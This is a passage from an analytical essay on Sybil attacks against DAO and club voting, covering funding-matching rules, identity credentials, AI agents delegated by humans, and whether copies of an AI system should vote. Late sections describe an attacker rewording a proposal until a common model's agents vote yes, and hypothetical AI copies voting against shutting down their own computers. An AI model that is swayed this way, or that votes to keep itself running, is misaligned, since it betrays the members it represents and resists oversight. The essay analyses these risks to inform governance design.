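Suppose four people each give $4 to a playground. Each of the six pairs of donors adds $8, so the ordinary claim is $48. If M is 4 and the donors have no other project in common, s is 4 for each pair, and the claim falls by half to $24. If the same four people also give $4 each to four other projects, s rises to 20 and the factor falls to one-sixth. The playground's claim is then $8, and the claims for all five projects total $40 instead of $240.

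This works well against a few rich donors who act together, but less well against many small false accounts, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. A hundred accounts that each give $1 to one project could ordinarily claim $9,900, and with M at 4 they can still claim $7,920.

Cluster matching deals better with large numbers of false accounts. In a simple version, the organizers sort donors into clusters and add up each cluster's donations before taking the square root. If the playground's four donors belong to four clusters, its claim is still $48. If they belong to two clusters of two, its claim is (√8 + √8)² − 16, or $16, and if they all belong to one, it is zero. A project supported only by a hundred false accounts in a single cluster would also have a claim of zero. Gitcoin's more elaborate rule also discounts donors who support the same projects.

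Gitcoin's live rounds provide little evidence of how well this works. Gitcoin used the rule together with Passport's scores in its 2024 round, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. The four donations to Recon that the rule discounted in 2025 might have come from false accounts, or from Recon users who were donating for the first time because they liked its work.

Honest people often agree for good reasons. In the housing cooperative, Carla and eleven neighbours voted alike because they followed a paid adviser, but twelve other members might do so because they live under the same leaking roof. A rule that uses only voting records would discount both groups equally, even though each member of the second group has a separate reason for wanting a builder. The ten newcomers to the choir had the same problem, since their friendships looked just like a false cluster. Discounting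 voters who agree is likely to hurt small language communities and towns that support their own projects the most.

Attackers can also make their accounts look different. Suppose a man with a hundred accounts has each one give $1 to five other projects, with a different selection each time. This costs him $500. If the disguise worked completely, it would restore his claim to $9,900, and he would profit if the fund paid more than about five cents per dollar claimed. Organizers could look for subtler similarities, but they would then catch more honest people with similar tastes.

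### Two chambers and a minimum number of people

A DAO can also require a proposal to pass two votes under different rules. Bennett and colleagues suggest combining a chamber that uses quadratic voting with one that uses token voting, though they don't test the idea. Someone who splits their money among many wallets can win cheaply in the quadratic chamber but still has to pay the full price in the token chamber.

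Their figures for Uniswap, about $303 million for the token chamber and $75,000 for the quadratic one, suggest that this particular combination would add little. An attacker who can afford the token chamber can easily afford the quadratic one too, so the quadratic chamber does almost nothing to restrain very large holders. It also makes obstruction cheap, because a proposal has to pass in both chambers and somebody can block it by spending $75,000 in the quadratic one.

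Optimism's original design had a Token House, where votes depend on tokens, and a Citizens' House, where each citizen has one vote. A large token holder can't win the Citizens' House with money alone unless he can buy citizens' credentials, which may again be cheap. At $30 per credential, the price in one report about World ID, matching the votes of 1,000 citizens would cost $30,000.

The damage from false citizens depends partly on which result is the default. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citizens are false. If a proposal needs 551 votes in their chamber, the false citizens can't pass one that most genuine citizens oppose, but they can help a minority block it. If the chamber can only veto proposals, and needs 551 votes to do so, the false citizens can't block a proposal that most genuine citizens support. But they can protect a bad proposal that has passed the token chamber unless 61 per cent of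 genuine citizens vote to veto it. A DAO could use the first rule for treasury spending, where a wrongful change is the greater danger, and the second for urgent repairs.

Bennett and colleagues also suggest an identity quorum. A proposal would need yes votes from at least *k* verified people as well as enough token-based votes. Because the quorum counts only support, false voters can't use it to block anything. If at most 100 of the verified people are false, a quorum of 150 guarantees at least 50 genuine supporters, though not a genuine majority.

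This rule can also fail when turnout is low. If turnout among 900 genuine members is only 7.5 per cent, as it was in Cambridge, the roughly 67 who vote can't meet a quorum of 150 even if they all agree. An attacker with 100 false members can meet it by persuading only 50 genuine members.

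## AI agents tied to one human each

A DAO member who has no time to read proposals can have an AI agent read them and vote for her. The agent is a program built on a language model that can read documents, use tools and sign transactions without her help at each step. It casts her vote and has none of its own. But copying software costs almost nothing, so if a DAO gave each agent a vote, she could run five hundred agents and control five hundred votes.

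The obvious remedy is to count all agents that trace back to the same human as one voter. Under this rule, it doesn't matter how capable the agents are or whether they are copies of each other. The DAO needs only reliable ways to link each agent to a person and to tell people apart.

### Agents that outnumber their owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, did not tie its agents to one human each. The security company Wiz got into its database through a flaw and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that the database listed about 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. That average doesn't show how unevenly the agents were spread. According to World, in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, a few people used large numbers of agents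 to promote particular tokens and distort the site's measures of engagement. World sells a remedy for this, so it benefits from making the claim, but Wiz's count makes the claim believable. An engineer at the World Foundation told DefiLlama, in *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, that some of Moltbook's supposed bots were humans posing as bots.

Agents can also sway a decision without casting any votes. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails, supposedly from constituents, to over 7,000 state legislators. AI wrote half of the emails and students wrote the rest. The AI's emails drew only 2 per cent fewer replies than the students'.

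### Personhood credentials

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a general remedy in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder must be able to use it under a different pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can link her activities even if the services and the issuer pool their records. They suggest that an AI agent could use such a credential to show that it acts for a real person without revealing who she is.

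The proposal doesn't specify who issues the credentials. World ID, which uses an iris scan and an anonymous proof, could do it, as could a government. But the limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so people could again vote twice in a DAO that accepted both.

### How AgentKit connects an agent to a person

In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people delegate their World ID to AI agents. It extends x402, a standard from Coinbase and Cloudflare that programs use to make small payments to websites. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* notes that one operator can run many agents that each pay, so payments alone can't show how many people are behind them. Wallet fees have the same weakness in quadratic voting.

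Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains the procedure. The agent's owner has her eyes scanned by an Orb, then registers the agent's wallet address in AgentBook, a smart contract that links wallets to verified people. Browserbase describes the registration as a one-time transaction. When the agent visits a website, it signs a message containing the site's address and a short expiry time, so that a thief can't record the message and use it later. The site checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

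The lookup gives the site an anonymous identifier called a humanId, which is the same for all agents registered by one person, so the site can tell that they belong together. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, the search service uses humanIds to give each person 100 free searches a month. Someone who registers 500 agents still gets only 100 free searches across all of them and has to pay for any more. This limit is already in use, but people have much less reason to cheat for a few free searches than for a vote over a treasury.

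AgentKit seems to protect privacy less well than an ordinary World ID proof. World ID's nullifier changes with each proposal, but a humanId has to stay the same so that a site can recognize a person's other agents. According to Exa's description, the identifier comes from a contract on a public blockchain, so every site that looks up the same wallet would presumably get the same identifier. Sites could then pool their records, and anyone who learned who owned one agent could find out what that person's other agents had done. This falls short of the second requirement that Adler and colleagues set. A DAO could instead ask for a fresh World ID proof on each proposal, but then the member would have to produce it herself or trust her agent with her secret key.

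AgentBook also doesn't record what is using the wallet, which could be one program, 500 copies sharing a key, or a person typing. World's chief product officer compared registration to granting power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*, and websites can still block people who abuse it.

The World Foundation engineer told DefiLlama that later versions would accept other credentials, such as passports with chips. This would let in people who live far from an Orb, but a person with two nationalities may have two passports. Unless World could link both passports and her iris scan to one account, she could get three humanIds.

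### Registries that identify agents without counting owners

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for registering agents. On Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, it consists of two smart contracts, according to Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*. One gives each agent its own token as an identifier, and the other collects feedback about agents. Base's *agent registration* gives three reasons to register: other agents can find yours, services can check that a request really came from it, and it can build up a reputation. None of these depends on how many agents you own. One owner can register 500 agents and get 500 valid identifiers, and according to the standard's security notes, Sybil attacks can inflate the reputations of fake agents.

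Other projects focus on whether an agent is authorized to act for a person. *Position* (2025), a paper on authenticated delegation, extends the protocols behind ordinary website logins so that a service can check for this authorization. The Decentralized Identity Foundation is developing an open standard for agent identity and delegation, described in *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. Such checks would catch an agent acting without permission, but one person can authorize any number of agents.

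*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) goes further by specifying what happens when an agent copies itself. It assumes a central registry, called the Provider. A user opens an account after an outside service confirms that she is human, and only users can register agents. If an agent copies itself, the copy can't register, so it has to use its parent's identity and keys.

The copies then share their parent's limits. To contact somebody else's agent, an agent gets a one-time key from the Provider and exchanges it for a token that expires after a set time or number of requests. In one example, the receiving agent's owner allows a calendar agent 15 keys. If each token is good for ten requests, the calendar agent can make 150 requests in total, even if it shares them with 499 copies. A DAO could likewise have copies share one vote.

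Syros and colleagues say that their design prevents Sybil attacks because each agent must have a unique identifier and be registered. This requirement stops an agent from inventing its own identities. In one of their eight simulated attacks, a program tries to register copies of itself and fails the human check. But one human may register many agents, and the Provider needs about a fifth of a second for each, so it could register five hundred in less than two minutes.

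Checking that a user is human also doesn't show that she hasn't registered before. SAGA identifies users by email address, so someone with two addresses could open two accounts unless the outside service checked for duplicates. SAGA links each agent strongly to its owner, but the owner's uniqueness depends on a certifier outside the design, as it did in Douceur's networks.

### Five hundred agents in one DAO

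Suppose Eva belongs to a DAO with 1,000 other members, each with one wallet and one agent. Eva has 500 agents, and each opens ten wallets. She supports a proposal that 600 of the other members oppose and 400 support.

| Votes attach to | Eva's votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets | 5,000 | Passes, 5,400 to 600 |
| Registered agents | 500 | Passes, 900 to 600 |
| Human credentials | 1 | Fails, 401 to 600 |

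Registration reduces Eva's votes only because she hasn't registered more agents. She could add another thousand to an ERC-8004 registry by paying the fees. In SAGA, each agent's name begins with its owner's email address, so the DAO could give each address one vote. Eva would then have one vote if she had only one account. With AgentKit, the DAO could give each humanId one vote.

The DAO would also need a rule for when Eva's agents vote differently. If it keeps the first vote it receives, one faulty agent can use up her vote before she notices. If it keeps the last, she can correct a mistake until voting closes, but anyone who steals one of her agents' keys can also change her vote at the last minute.

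Counting votes by human rather than by agent doesn't limit what a member's agents do before the vote. They could fill the forum with 500 differently worded arguments for the proposal and make it seem popular to other members. The DAO could also limit posts per human, as Exa does with searches, but members would then lose some anonymity in debate.

### One person, one bot

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each piece of legislation. Each citizen would train her agent on her political views, ethical intuitions and preferences about public spending. She could decide how much freedom it had and step in to vote herself. Lavi hopes this would make direct democracy, in which citizens decide on laws themselves, possible in a large country where nobody has time to read every bill.

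The idea goes back at least to a 2018 talk. Lavi also discusses a later version, in which Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues (2024) built simple "digital twins" of voters from their demographics and their choices between pairs of options. These twins are far less capable than an agent that could vote as its owner would on an unfamiliar bill.

DAOs also have low turnout, and some are considering a similar solution. The Near Foundation, which oversees the NEAR blockchain, is developing AI delegates that learn a member's preferences and vote on her behalf, according to MEXC News' *Near Foundation is working on an AI ‘digital twin’ for governance votes*. The foundation plans to start with something like a chatbot, then introduce delegates that represent large groups, and finally give each member her own. The middle stage is the riskiest for independence, because a single mistaken delegate could misdirect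 a whole group's votes.

If the agents voted as their owners would have, they would make the safe voting rules much easier to use. In the club with 100 false accounts and 300 absent members, a motion that the false accounts opposed needed support from 551 of the 600 genuine members who voted. If the absent members' agents voted too, the motion would need 551 of 900.

Lavi assumes that researchers will fix errors and bias in the models, and considers three problems that would remain. The first is populism. Voters who have no responsibility for the results may make careless choices, and propaganda can mislead their agents as well as them. She suggests constitutional limits, separate procedures for different kinds of law, and letting citizens choose their agents' sources. But if a million people choose the same newspaper, whoever controls it can influence a million agents at once.

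On privacy, Lavi points out that armies and banks manage to protect digital secrets, and that people now care less about keeping their politics private. She adds that political anonymity matters less when power is widely shared. She underrates the secret ballot, which also protects people from employers, landlords and vote buyers. An agent could make their pressure more effective, because its instructions are a written record of how it will vote. The builder who bought Boris's vote in the housing cooperative could check it by asking to see his agent's settings.

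Lavi considers power the most serious problem, because somebody in authority would have to set up the system and then give up most of that authority. She has no solution, but argues, in a version of Pascal's wager, that even a small chance of success justifies developing the idea. A DAO could adopt such a system by a vote, without needing a selfless government. But the company that supplied the agents could gain a great deal of power, since a single software update might change how all of them voted.

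### Renting a credential to an agent's operator

In Eva's DAO, the rule of one vote per human works because she has only one credential. She needs 200 more votes to win. She could pay 200 people outside the DAO to join and register her agents' wallets under their World IDs, and the proposal would pass by 601 to 600. World IDs reportedly sell for $30 each on the black market, so this would cost her $6,000.

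Delegation makes such a deal easier than it was at Idena, where operators had to pay people for every test. With AgentKit, a person registers a wallet once, and the agent then acts without her. She keeps her own key, and Eva doesn't have to worry about a phone face check. The transaction looks the same whether the person registers her own agent or Eva's.

A DAO would find it hard to ban operators from renting members' credentials without also banning legitimate services. Many honest members will prefer an agent run by a company, which may hold their wallet keys. If 10,000 customers use the same company, the ledger will look much the same as if one operator had rented 10,000 credentials. The important differences are whether each customer knows how her agent votes and can overrule it or leave the service.

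The DAO could require members to renew each delegation personally, perhaps every three months. Eva would then have to find and pay the same 200 people four times a year, and some might refuse or raise their price. But busy members, the people the agents were supposed to help, would forget to renew and lose their votes.

Another defence is to let a member secretly overrule her agent, much as MACI lets voters secretly replace their keys. But a person who rented out her credential and has never heard of the DAO has no reason to cast a secret vote in it.

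### Agents that make the same mistakes

Even if nobody rents out a credential, thousands of honest members may choose agents built on the same model, and those agents could misunderstand a proposal in the same way. Agents voting alike is not a problem when the votes reflect what their members want. If most members want lower fees, their agents should vote for lower fees.

Suppose a DAO has 10,000 members, of whom 5,200 would support a proposal and 4,800 would oppose it if they read it carefully. If each agent has an independent 10 per cent chance of voting against its owner's wishes, the errors mostly cancel out. The expected result is 5,160 to 4,840, and the proposal almost certainly passes. If instead a misleading clause causes 10 per cent of the supporters' agents to vote no, while the opponents' agents make no mistakes, the proposal fails by 5,320 to 4,680, even though fewer agents are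 wrong.

For questions on which agents pool their judgement, such as whether a contract is safe, there is a standard formula for the loss. If n agents are equally reliable and every pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 10,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about ten. Adding another million agents would leave it at about ten, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

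Current models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Switching some members to another company's model may therefore help less than expected.

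These results come from test questions rather than votes, and agents with different instructions from their owners might disagree more. Results on the Idena puzzles also suggest that models tend to make the same errors. Combining 15 models gave a score of about 85 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the best single model. If all 15 had been right 78 per cent of the time and their errors had been independent, a majority of them would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. The weaker models in the group must account for part of the gap.

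An attacker can exploit shared errors by giving his proposal a misleading description, as Beanstalk's attacker did. If most members' agents run on a widely available model, he can privately test the description on his own copy and rewrite it until the model votes yes, which he couldn't do with thousands of human voters.

A DAO can reduce this risk by having agents check what a proposal's code would do instead of relying on its description. It could also let agents decide small grants but require an identity quorum for large payments. The quorum would count only members who approve the payment personally. That would stop a payment that only the agents had approved, though low turnout could again make the quorum hard to reach.

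## AI systems with votes of their own: is a copy a false voter or a new one?

Eva's 500 agents had no claim to votes of their own, because they all worked for her. Some AI systems might one day have such a claim, as members of a DAO or even as citizens. Governments have shown little interest so far. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI agents and blockchains interact, reports that the European Union has withdrawn a proposal for "electronic personhood" and that other jurisdictions share its reluctance.

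Suppose an AI system called Juno is entitled to vote in a club with 1,000 human members. Juno makes 999 copies of itself. A copy is a running AI system that starts from the same stored state as another, and all the copies descended from one original form a lineage. Each of the 1,000 Junos runs on its own computer and asks for a vote.

The man who outvoted his online club from a thousand accounts falsely claimed that a thousand people supported the motion. Once the club knew which accounts were his, it could strike off 999 of them. Juno's copies may be telling the truth when they vote as separate voters, because each one reads the motion and makes up its own mind, and if one stops running, the others carry on. Even if the club had the trusted certifier that Douceur's networks lacked, with a complete record of which copy runs on which computer and when it started, the club would still have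 to decide how many votes the copies should have.

If each copy is a separate entity, Juno's lineage meets three of the four conditions that a headcount relies on, and only independence is in doubt. A check for duplicate registrations would find nothing wrong.

Juno could also open a thousand accounts without making any copies, so a club that gave votes to copies would still need to find out which accounts had a copy behind them.

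### Exact reproduction

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe fast, exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program, and people can build more hardware as long as the income from it covers the cost. A population of digital minds could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in several centuries, and each new copy would be an adult from the start.

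They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person it came from. But they say that if copies do count as new people, ordinary democratic principles would entitle an enormous majority of digital minds to political control, including control over taxes, benefits and property law.

In the 2013 post *Ideas wanted*, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked readers of the forum Less Wrong what would happen to "one person, one vote" in a world of ems, human minds that run as software. The economist Robin Hanson had described such a world. The replies contain early versions of several proposals that people still discuss.

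### One will, one vote

One argument would give Juno's whole lineage a single vote.

1. Each vote should record one will, meaning what somebody wants and would decide.
2. Copies of the same original have one will between them.
3. So the copies should have one vote between them.

The second premise is most plausible at the moment of copying, but even then it depends on what the copies want. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) observe in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that copying produces agents with identical motives if their goals are "non-indexical", meaning that they don't refer to whoever has them. If Juno wants a forest to survive, so does every copy. But if Juno wants to keep running, each copy wants that for itself, and the thousand copies will disagree about a motion to shut down half of their computers.

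After that, different experiences make them diverge. In *Strange Intelligence*, a draft paper on AI persons with unhumanlike lives, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines an AI called Shriya who duplicates herself. In *New in Draft*, the excerpt he put online, Shriya-1 works as a scientist while Shriya-2 stays at home with a newborn. Before long they have different memories, skills and habits, and they could easily disagree about whether to spend public money on laboratories or childcare.

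Human voters also cast doubt on the first premise. Identical twins come from one fertilized egg, and each has a vote. They have separate brains and lives, so they are not exact copies and show only that a common origin is not enough to merge two votes. A couple who have voted the same way in every election for fifty years are a harder case for the argument. They express one opinion with two votes, yet few people would say that either of them should lose a vote.

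A defender might reply that either of them could still change her mind, but so could a copy. A better reply is that nobody can produce such couples in bulk. Parents do try to raise voters who agree with them, and a commenter on *Ideas wanted* pointed out that children's politics already resemble their parents'. But a child takes eighteen years to reach voting age and may then vote differently. The argument's force therefore comes from the danger that somebody could mass-produce votes, and it would be just as strong if each copy had a will of its own.

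How to interpret agreement between copies also depends on the purpose of the vote. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the philosopher contrasts voting to collect diverse perspectives in search of the truth with voting to count preferences. If the club wants to know whether a bridge is safe, a thousand copies who reason identically add little to what one would contribute. But if the club is deciding where to build the bridge, and each copy has to use it, each has a preference to count.

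### A vote for each mind

The opposing argument gives every copy a full vote.

1. Every mind that has the relevant standing, and has to live with the club's decisions, should have an equal vote.
2. If Juno has that standing, so does an exact copy of Juno.
3. Each running copy is a separate mind.
4. So each copy should have an equal vote.

A principle from Shulman and Bostrom supports the second premise. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, however each came into existence. Denying Juno's copies any standing because they began as copies would violate this principle.

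The third premise is less secure. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, a second copy adds something that matters morally, but it is not necessarily a second person. It may also be hard to say where one mind ends. Schwitzgebel notes that a current language model spreads its work over several processors, each of which handles many conversations at once. The number of voters would differ greatly depending on whether one counted the conversations, the processors or the model.

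Minds that can merge are even harder to count. *how robots and monsters might break* (2015), an earlier post on Schwitzgebel's blog, describes a being that divides into a million individuals, claims a vote and a welfare payment for each, and then merges back into one individual who keeps all the benefits. Equal rights presuppose that the individuals who hold them can be counted and will last. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* similarly criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because it adapts the spirit of a human rights declaration to beings who may not fit the declaration's categories.

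The first premise, that moral standing entitles a copy to an equal vote, needs more support than it usually gets. Sebo distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a decision should take into account, from participants, who help to make it. Ordinary adult humans are both. A copy could be a stakeholder without having a full vote, as children are now, though a disenfranchised group has to trust others to represent it fairly.

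Bostrom and Shulman also deny that equal status always requires equal treatment. They give the example of mass copying, where a state might limit the political power of illegally produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. They suggest testing such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans. They expect that if humans could produce any number of exact duplicates, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". A rule that passes this test doesn't single out machines. But Bostrom and Shulman also warn that people have used similar arguments for privilege to justify oppressing other humans, so anyone who proposes a lesser vote for copies should have to show that copying is the real reason.

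### What a million dollars buys

If the club accepts the argument for a vote per mind, the number of votes a lineage has depends on its money. Let c be the cost of making and running one copy until it has voted. A budget of B then pays for

B/c

copies, rounded down, and each has a vote. At $10 per copy, $1 million buys 100,000 votes. Each of those voters has the same vote as any human, but the sponsor has bought them at $10 apiece.

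The sponsor doesn't need to control the copies after he makes them, because he can choose a mind that already agrees with him, test it on similar questions, and then copy it. Low turnout also helps him. Xia and colleagues cite a study that found average participation of 6.3 per cent in DAOs. At that rate, an electorate of 1.5 million people would cast 94,500 votes, so his 100,000 copies could outvote them.

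Competition between sponsors doesn't restore equality. Suppose there are N human voters and several sponsors who spend a total of S on copies. A sponsor who spends B has a share of all votes equal to

B / (cN + S).

As c falls, cN goes to zero and the share approaches B/S, the sponsor's fraction of the spending. The table shows this for 300,000 human voters and two sponsors, one with $1 million and one with $4 million.

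| Cost per copy | Humans' share of votes | $1 million sponsor | $4 million sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| $100 | 85.7% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| $10 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| $1 | 5.7% | 18.9% | 75.5% |
| 10 cents | 0.6% | 19.9% | 79.5% |

If each copy costs ten cents, the result is close to token voting between the two sponsors. The cost per voter sets the price of a vote but doesn't limit how many votes a rich sponsor can buy, as with the fees for splitting tokens under quadratic voting.

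The copies may also pay for themselves. If each one costs $10 a month to run and earns $12, the first 100,000 can pay for 120,000 the next month, and after a year there are almost 900,000. This growth can't continue indefinitely. Shulman and Bostrom expect that unrestricted copying could push wages down until a copy earned only what it cost to run. Even then, each copy would cover its own costs, so the sponsor would get its vote for free.

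### How existing defences treat copies

Token voting handles copying best because voting power depends on tokens rather than the number of entities. If Juno divides 1,000 tokens among 1,000 copies, the lineage still has 1,000 votes. But a new copy without tokens has no vote, so token voting is incompatible with giving each mind a vote, and it provides no other basis for representing that copy.

Penalties deter fraud less when voters can be copied. In Proof of Humanity, a member who vouches for a false applicant loses her place in the register, which deters her because she has only one. Bostrom and Shulman point out that groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal would not fear personal punishment. A thousand copies could each vouch for one false applicant and accept expulsion. To deter them, the penalty would have to fall on the lineage or on whoever made the copies.

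World ID relies on human bodies being slow to produce and each belonging to one person, but a program has no iris to scan. A registrar could inspect the bodies of AI systems that run in robots, and each vote would then cost at least as much as a robot body. At a hypothetical $20,000 per body, $1 million would buy fifty votes. Software that moves between computers has no such body to inspect.

Defenses based on social graphs rely on attack edges being scarce, and they fail when Juno is copied. Every copy remembers Juno's friends and knows everything Juno knew about them. If thirty friends accept all 999 copies, the graph gains 29,970 links. These are not attack edges in the usual sense, because nobody deceived anyone. If the friends refuse, the copies can link only to each other, and a program like SybilRank will wrongly classify them as fake identities created by one person, as it might have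 done with the ten real newcomers to the choir.

Simultaneous tests don't stop copies either, because a thousand copies can take the test at the same time and each passes honestly. The sponsor needs the extra computers only during the test, much as Idena's operators needed their workers for only half an hour.

A test can't even show that there are a thousand copies, because one fast mind could pass it for a thousand accounts. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than people. A mind running a hundred times faster would have the equivalent of 200 minutes in Idena's two-minute session, enough to take the test for a hundred accounts one after another. The test then measures computing power, so it has the same weakness as Douceur's puzzles.

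Secret ballots and MACI deter vote buying because a seller can take the money and vote differently without the buyer finding out. They don't deter a sponsor who pays to copy an AI that sincerely agrees with him. Even if each copy has sole control of its key and complete privacy, it will vote the way he wants because it already shares his view.

Discounting votes that agree addresses the problem more directly. The formula for correlated judgements gives a thousand copies the weight of one voter if they always agree, about two if the correlation between them is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1. A group of copies would therefore gain influence as its members' judgements became less correlated. But the formula measures how much information a group adds, so it is better suited to deciding whether a bridge is safe than where to build it. On a proposal to switch off the building where all thousand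 copies run, they would vote alike because each has the same thing to lose, and the formula would give them the weight of one voter.

The copies can also manipulate the discount. Suppose each copy tosses a coin on ninety motions that don't matter to it, and all the copies vote together on ten that do, five yes and five no. The correlation over all hundred motions is then about 0.1, and the lineage has the weight of ten voters instead of the intended one.

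Rules that allow for a known share of false voters depend on someone identifying the false voters. In a club of 600 humans and 400 copies, a simple majority is enough if the copies are genuine voters. But if they are false, their 40% share exceeds the one-third limit, and under a safe rule they can block any change the humans want.

Xia and colleagues want DAOs to be able to cap the share of voting power that AI systems hold. To enforce a cap, a DAO has to tell AI voters from human ones and prevent anyone from creating extra identities. They find that no current standard guarantees this. They reviewed 70 Ethereum standards and proposals, of which 13 were aimed directly at AI or agents, and only two of those 13 were final.

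If a DAO could enforce a cap of 10 per cent on AI systems' share of the vote, even a million copies couldn't outvote a united human majority. But if each copy had an equal share of the 10 per cent, the richest sponsor would take most of it by running the most copies, and AI systems without copies would have almost no say. Better identity standards won't settle this, because a DAO would first have to decide what counts as one AI voter. Xia and colleagues assume an answer in their formal model, which starts with a finite set of agents, each with its own identifier.

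### One vote per lineage

If each lineage has one vote, copying adds no votes. Idena's rule of one vote per pool worked this way, and so does a limit of one vote for each human's agents. The club would need a record of descent and a way for each lineage to settle its vote, such as an internal majority, but it wouldn't have to decide whether copies are persons or measure how far they have diverged.

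The rule is fairest to recent copies. Twenty years after they separated, Shriya-1 and Shriya-2 would still share a vote, and in a lineage of a thousand, 501 members could decide how that vote is cast against the wishes of the other 499. The rule's effect also depends on where a lineage begins. If a company trains one model and a million employers each run a copy, a strict rule gives all the copies one vote between them. If a lineage begins whenever someone customizes a copy, the company can gain votes by making small changes to its copies.

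For the same reason, a sponsor would probably try to disguise copies as originals. It could alter a copy slightly, erase the record of where it came from and register it as a new mind. Compound's attackers may have hidden the size of their holdings in a similar way, by using many wallets. Schwitzgebel observes that random or deliberate variation blurs the line between duplicating a mind and creating one. Investigators would have to draw that line somewhere, and sponsors would learn how much variation was enough to pass. If a convincing disguise costs $10,000, a sponsor could still buy a hundred votes for $1 million, though that is far fewer than 100,000.

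### A vote divided at copying

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their own voting power with the copies. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* had already proposed this, noting that total voting power would then stay constant. If Juno makes 999 copies, each of the thousand has a thousandth of a vote, and the balance changes only when one of them changes its mind. If 400 of them come to oppose a motion, 0.4 of a vote moves to the other side. If the lineage instead cast one vote decided by its majority, that disagreement would not show up in the result.

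A vote divided among copies can keep being divided indefinitely. If Juno and its descendants each make one copy a year, every member of the lineage has 1/1,024 of a vote after ten years. Human families produce new adults with full votes in every generation, so the AI share of the total vote would keep falling even if the AI population grew. A commenter raised the same difficulty about dividing property and welfare payments, where a hundredth of a share may be too little to live on.

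Dividing a vote among copies also lets people attack someone else's vote. A thief who makes 999 unauthorized copies of Juno would reduce the original's vote to a thousandth. The club could deny stolen copies a share, but then a mind with Juno's memories and abilities would have no vote because of someone else's crime.

Deleting copies is probably the easier route for a sponsor. When a copy stops running, its fraction of the vote would most naturally pass to the rest of its lineage. Whoever controls the computers could then make a thousand copies, see how each one means to vote, and delete those that disagree with him. Idena's pool operators had a similar power, since they could close accounts in their pools and usually keep the stake. If a deleted copy's fraction disappears instead, the sponsor gains less, but he can still remove opposing votes from the count.

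### Licensed copying

A state could limit the number of copies and give each one a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom compare copying to people being able to have a baby every few minutes. They think a society in that position would limit reproduction, perhaps by a quota of permits or by requiring parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs. Limiting copies in this way avoids a permanent class of minds with fractional votes, and a bond would also protect copies from being left without support after they are made.

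The quota has to be strict. Schwitzgebel considers letting each AI person divide once a year and notes that the population could still double every year, a thousandfold increase in a decade. If the state sells permits, the price of a permit becomes part of the price of a vote. A lottery with a ban on resale would be better if the state could enforce the ban.

Unlicensed copying would be hard to prevent. One commenter on *Ideas wanted* compared licensing to copyright, which has not stopped people from copying software, and predicted either a huge majority of voteless copies or an illegal population that the government would brutally repress. Another suggested transferring the offender's property and rights to the illegal copy. This would deter someone who cares more about the original than about the copy, but a further reply pointed out that an em about to be copied has no reason to favor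 the original.

Without making an illegal copy, a sponsor could obtain a licence for one mind and later use it to run another that votes as he wishes. Buyers of World IDs did something similar when they used credentials obtained with other people's eye scans. To catch this, the licensing authority would need access to the computers so that it could keep checking which mind was running.

### Votes tied to registered hardware

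Computers are easier to count than minds because they take up space, use electricity, cost money and stay where an inspector can find them. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need to monitor any hardware capable of running digital minds, including private computers, because someone could otherwise secretly imprison or mistreat a mind. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and erase its own memory of everything else.

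But if every mind on a registered computer has a vote, registration does little to limit the number of votes. A $10,000 machine that can run a thousand copies brings the hardware cost back to $10 per vote. Maleki and colleagues found the same weakness in phone verification.

A rule of one vote per machine would close this gap but create other problems. Two unrelated minds that share a computer would have to share a vote, and a mind with ten computers would get ten votes. The club would in effect be using token voting, with computers as the tokens, and an attacker could rent machines for the vote, as others have borrowed tokens. He could also tamper with the chip that identifies a machine, or bribe the manufacturer to certify machines that don't exist. Buterin raised the same worry about the Orb.

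Inspection may be more useful for supporting a licensing or lineage rule, because it could reveal unregistered copies. But Bostrom and Shulman caution that cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

### A waiting period

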